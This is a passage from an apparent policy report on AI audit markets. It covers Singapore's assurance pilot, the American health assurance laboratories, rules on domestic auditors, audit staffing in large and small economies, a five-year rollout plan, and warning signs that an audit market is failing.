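These lessons are more useful than another list of principles because they came from paid-for systems with real users. But the pilot is limited as evidence. The deployers volunteered, so it shows little about companies with something to hide. Each tester worked on a different application, so the results can't show whether two firms would have reached the same conclusion about the same one. The pilot succeeded in finding faults, but it doesn't show how many deployers would buy testing without an organised programme. In July 2025, Singapore followed it with a continuing version, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also accepts AI agents.

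### America's health assurance laboratories

In the United States, hospitals and technology companies tried to build an assurance market for medical AI. In December 2023, members of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published a proposal in the medical journal *JAMA* for a national network of assurance laboratories. The laboratories, many of them probably at large academic hospitals, would test medical AI on their patients' data and publish the results. A small hospital could consult those results instead of testing each product itself. Two senior federal health officials co-wrote the proposal.

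Critics first objected to who would run it. CHAI's members included Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, which develop AI themselves. Start-ups feared that larger competitors would control their access to the market, and Republican members of Congress questioned the government's closeness to the group. The federal officials gave up their roles with CHAI in 2024. CHAI's draft rules required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers, but disclosure doesn't stop a hospital from testing a rival's product.

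A second objection would have applied even if the laboratories had been fully independent. Medical AI can work well in one hospital and badly in another because patients, equipment and record-keeping differ. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers found that a widely used sepsis alert missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases among their own hospital's patients. A rural hospital in Mississippi might rely on a good result from a laboratory in Minnesota when it should have run its own test.

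The network has not become the national system its founders described. The Trump administration distanced itself from CHAI in 2025. That September, CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI and planned a voluntary certification for hospitals. This approach relies more on each hospital to check and monitor its own tools.

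In light of both objections, a government that wants shared laboratories should keep organisations that sell AI out of the laboratories' governance and treat a central test as the first half of an audit. The laboratory could test the product thoroughly once, and a local auditor could then run a smaller test on each hospital's patients.

### How much has to be domestic

"Domestic" can mean that a firm's owners are local, that its staff are local, or that the data stays in the country, and each matters for a different reason. A foreign-owned firm with an office in the lender's city can still employ local people and keep applicants' records on local computers.

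National security is the best reason to insist on local ownership. A government may not want a foreign company to know how to defeat the AI that runs its power grid. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the answer "sovereign assurance", meaning domestic firms that can evaluate models to a high standard. But a domestic auditor needs access to the model. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI did not regain access for 17 days. A country that relies on foreign models needs agreements about access as well as its own testers.

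Local law and language matter for far more systems. An auditor from abroad may not know which postcodes closely track ethnicity, or that a polite phrase in a customer's language can be a refusal. In late 2024, Singapore had people from nine Asian countries test language models for cultural bias, partly in their own languages, because tests written in English for Western users would have missed much of it. This is a reason to hire local people, though they can work for a foreign firm.

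Creating jobs is a weaker reason to reserve audits for domestic firms. Suppose a small state needs 150 full audits a year, each taking 400 hours. That work would employ about 43 people. If the restriction raised the price of an audit from $150,000 to $195,000, companies would pay an extra $6.75 million a year, or about $157,000 per job. Some of those people would have worked in audit anyway, so the cost per new job would be higher.

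A local-ownership rule could also break trade commitments. World Trade Organization rules limit discrimination in how countries test imported products and encourage them to accept reliable test results from abroad. For services such as auditing, the limits depend on what each country has promised. The rules include security exceptions, but a government would struggle to apply them to a tool that screens CVs.

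An alternative is mutual recognition, in which two countries agree to accept each other's audits, usually because each trusts how the other supervises its auditors. Singapore has such agreements with Finland and Germany for its cybersecurity labels on consumer devices. The EU's AI Act allows testing organisations from outside the EU to act as notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU. The 2020 trade deal between Britain and the EU left out general recognition of each other's testing organisations, so a British firm that wants to certify biometric systems for the EU market may need to set up in the EU.

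### A large economy and a small state

Carrying out the same law takes far more people in a large economy than in a small one. The table uses the 400-hour audit team described earlier.

| | Large economy: 6,000 audits a year | Small state: 150 audits a year |
|---|---|---|
| All auditors | about 1,714 | about 43 |
| Statistics and machine learning | about 514 | about 13 |
| Security testing | about 171 | about 4 |

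The large economy can support dozens of firms and train its own specialists, while the small state has work for about four security testers. If three firms competed for that work, each could employ little more than one tester and would have nobody to step in when that tester fell ill or had a conflict of interest.

A small state that imports most of its AI should import much of the testing too. If a local lender uses a foreign vendor's credit model, for example, the state could accept an approved foreign auditor's report on the model, which is the same everywhere, and require a local auditor to check the lender's applicants, cut-off score and complaints. The state would need its own experts to judge the foreign reports, probably a handful at the regulator and a few more at a university.

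Neighbouring states could also share a register of approved auditors and a secret test set. The Tony Blair Institute's *AI isolationism “would be a mistake”* (2026) argues that sovereignty over AI means strategic agency rather than self-sufficiency, and recommends that governments decide what to control, what to steer and where to depend on others. The paper is about AI in general, but its distinction suits auditing. A small state might control audits of its power grid and tax system, steer audits of lending by setting the criteria, and depend on foreign auditors to red-team large language models.

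A large economy can afford more domestic capacity, but closing its market to foreign auditors would still be a mistake at first. If it is short of people with machine-learning skills, those auditors could fill the gap while it trains more.

### A sequence over five years

The order matters because each stage gives the next one something it needs. The numbers in this plan are illustrative.

| Year | What the government does | Test for passing the stage |
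|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes a law with fixed dates, opens a register, and pays for trial audits of 20 systems, each by two firms working separately | The two firms reach the same main conclusions on at least 16 of the 20 |
| 2 | Approves the first firms and buys audits of its own high-risk systems | At least six unconnected firms qualify, with 20% more staff hours than year 3 will need |
| 3 | Starts the duty for systems that affect more than 100,000 people a year | 90% of audits arrive on time, and repeat audits find a missed serious fault in fewer than 10% |
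| 4 | Extends full audits to systems that affect more than 10,000 people | No firm does more than 30% of the audits, and most serious faults stay repaired for six months |
| 5 | Adds limited audits for smaller systems and ends the grants | Audit firms earn at least 80% of their audit income from private clients |

The trial audits would be worth their cost of about $6 million (20 systems × 2 audits × $150,000). If two competent firms often disagree about the same system, the criteria are too vague to enforce, and compulsory audits would only make the disagreement more expensive. Even a pass would be rough evidence, because agreement on 16 of 20 systems is consistent with a true agreement rate of about 58% to 92%. The regulator should therefore keep commissioning some double audits in later years.

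Failing a test should reduce what the next stage covers but not delay it, so that the statistician's employer still knows that customers are coming. If the trial firms agreed on approval ratios but not on explanations to applicants, the first compulsory audits could cover only the ratios. If only half the necessary staff were available in year 3, the duty could begin with the systems that affect the most people.

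A small state could combine the first two years by joining another country's trials. It should still run a few of its own to find out how well foreign methods work on local data.

### Signs that the market is failing

An audit market can become concentrated early. Three accounting firms did 17 of the 19 first-round audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. Competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. The total here is about 3,500, and American authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. With so few platforms this may not matter much, but a similar figure in the market for auditing 400 lenders would leave the regulator afraid to suspend a large firm. The regulator could respond by splitting contracts into smaller parts, approving specialists for one kind of audit, or setting aside some assignments for newer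 firms.

Falling prices are harder to interpret, because better tools can make an audit cheaper without making it worse. The regulator should therefore ask audit firms for the hours they worked as well as the fees they charged. If the price of a credit-model audit fell from $150,000 to $60,000 while the hourly rate stayed at $375, the fee would pay for only 160 hours of work instead of 400. In the earlier estimate, AI tools reduced the work to 300 hours. If the firm could not explain the remaining 140-hour difference, it would probably be skipping tests, and the regulator should repeat some of its audits before the next contracts come up for renewal.

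Subsidies can hide a lack of customers for years. Grants for tools and conferences produce visible activity, and the firms that receive them will ask for more. A government can find out sooner whether companies will pay for audits by reducing its share of the cost of each trial audit, from all of it in the first year to half in the second and a quarter in the third. If most companies drop out when they have to pay half, or $75,000, the government learns that they don't think the audit is worth that much to them. It then has to decide whether audits benefit the public enough to justify requiring them or paying their whole cost.
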